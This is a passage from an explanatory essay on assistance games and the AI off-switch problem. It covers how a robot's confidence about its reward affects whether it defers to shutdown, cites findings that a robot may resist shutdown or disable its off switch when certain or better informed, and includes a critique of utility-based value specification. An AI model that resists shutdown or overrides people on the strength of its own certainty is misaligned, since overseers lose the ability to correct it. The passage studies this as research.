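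Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to interpret moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted one block in each place would do best to put theirs on top, since that makes their goal unmistakable. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the other shape, and complete it. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, this works for any nonzero probability the robot initially gave that shape. This answers the objection for a skewed prior, in a class of games where signalling doesn't make the person worse off. It doesn't help Carey's faulty robot, because none of that robot's candidate rewards matches the true one.

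### When the robot has little left to learn

In the off-switch game, the benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The table uses the same payoffs as before and adds a person who makes the wrong decision some of the time:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
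|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 2.10 | 42% |
| 99% | 2.92 | 2.97 | 1.7% |
| 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0% |

A robot that is 70% confident its action is right should defer even to a fairly poor judge, but at 99% confidence it should no longer consult a person who is wrong one time in fifty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that the robot never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but that if the person makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the reward.

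Within the model, a robot that is certain and correct about what people want doesn't need correcting, and overruling a mistaken person would serve that person's interests. From outside, however, this robot looks the same as one that is certain but wrong. If the robot's model of human behaviour is wrong, more data can even make such mistaken certainty more common.

Another reply is that demonstrations never remove all the ambiguity about the reward, so a robot that represents its uncertainty accurately would always have something left to learn. That uncertainty helps only when the remaining candidate rewards favor different next actions. A robot unsure whether the reward is for pushing or for getting the door open has no reason to defer to a person until it reaches a door that opens by pulling.

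Garber and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Oversight Game*, found that even a robot with the right goal may resist shutdown when it has information that the person lacks. *Human Control* (2023) gives one proof that an assistance-game robot will shut down on request, but the proof requires, among other things, that the robot know what the person has observed and that the person never request shutdown unnecessarily.

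Some researchers therefore build obedience into the design, as Carey's module does, instead of relying on uncertainty, so that it does not disappear when the robot becomes confident. According to *The Oversight Game*, Nayebi (2025) ranks the agent's objectives in strict order of priority, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are equal, and proves that such an agent meets standard criteria for accepting correction.

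### Whether people have a reward to find

All of these methods assume that at least one candidate reward could be right. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies this for human values in general. A utility function, the counterpart of the intended reward, puts every outcome on one scale. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty often have no common measure, so no correct scale exists. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and represents doubt only about which one it is.

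Suppose a robot in a care home sees a resident fall, and she asks it not to tell anyone. The robot might calculate a 70% chance that she values her privacy more than her safety. If Berlin is right, there may be no fact about which she values more, and watching her for longer won't produce one.

Spizzirri adds that records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and that a capable system changes the world its values came from. For example, an assistant may learn to get a user's consent before acting, then build so much trust that the user consents to almost anything. He accepts that assistance games are an improvement because the machine defers to correction, but objects that the machine still optimizes within a fixed model of what preferences are.

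A designer could instead keep several objectives and leave some outcomes unranked. Spizzirri argues that the robot still has to act, which requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a person's decision each time. He thinks asking a person does not scale, but whether it does depends on how often such conflicts arise. A care robot that meets one a month can ask each time, while a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't. Spizzirri thinks updating the target regularly is better, but says that current methods only replace one fixed target with another.

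His argument depends on Berlin's view of values, which is influential but contested. He does not claim to prove that every fixed specification must fail, and he accepts that they are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, which would include an arm that stacks bricks. For more autonomous systems, he wants values that keep developing through interaction with people, but he leaves open whether anyone can build such systems.

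*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) raises a more practical difficulty, which remains even if people do have utility functions. Knowing what someone wants is different from having a mandate to act on it. A robot might correctly infer that a person wants the papers on their desk sorted, but the person may not want it done by a robot, or done now.
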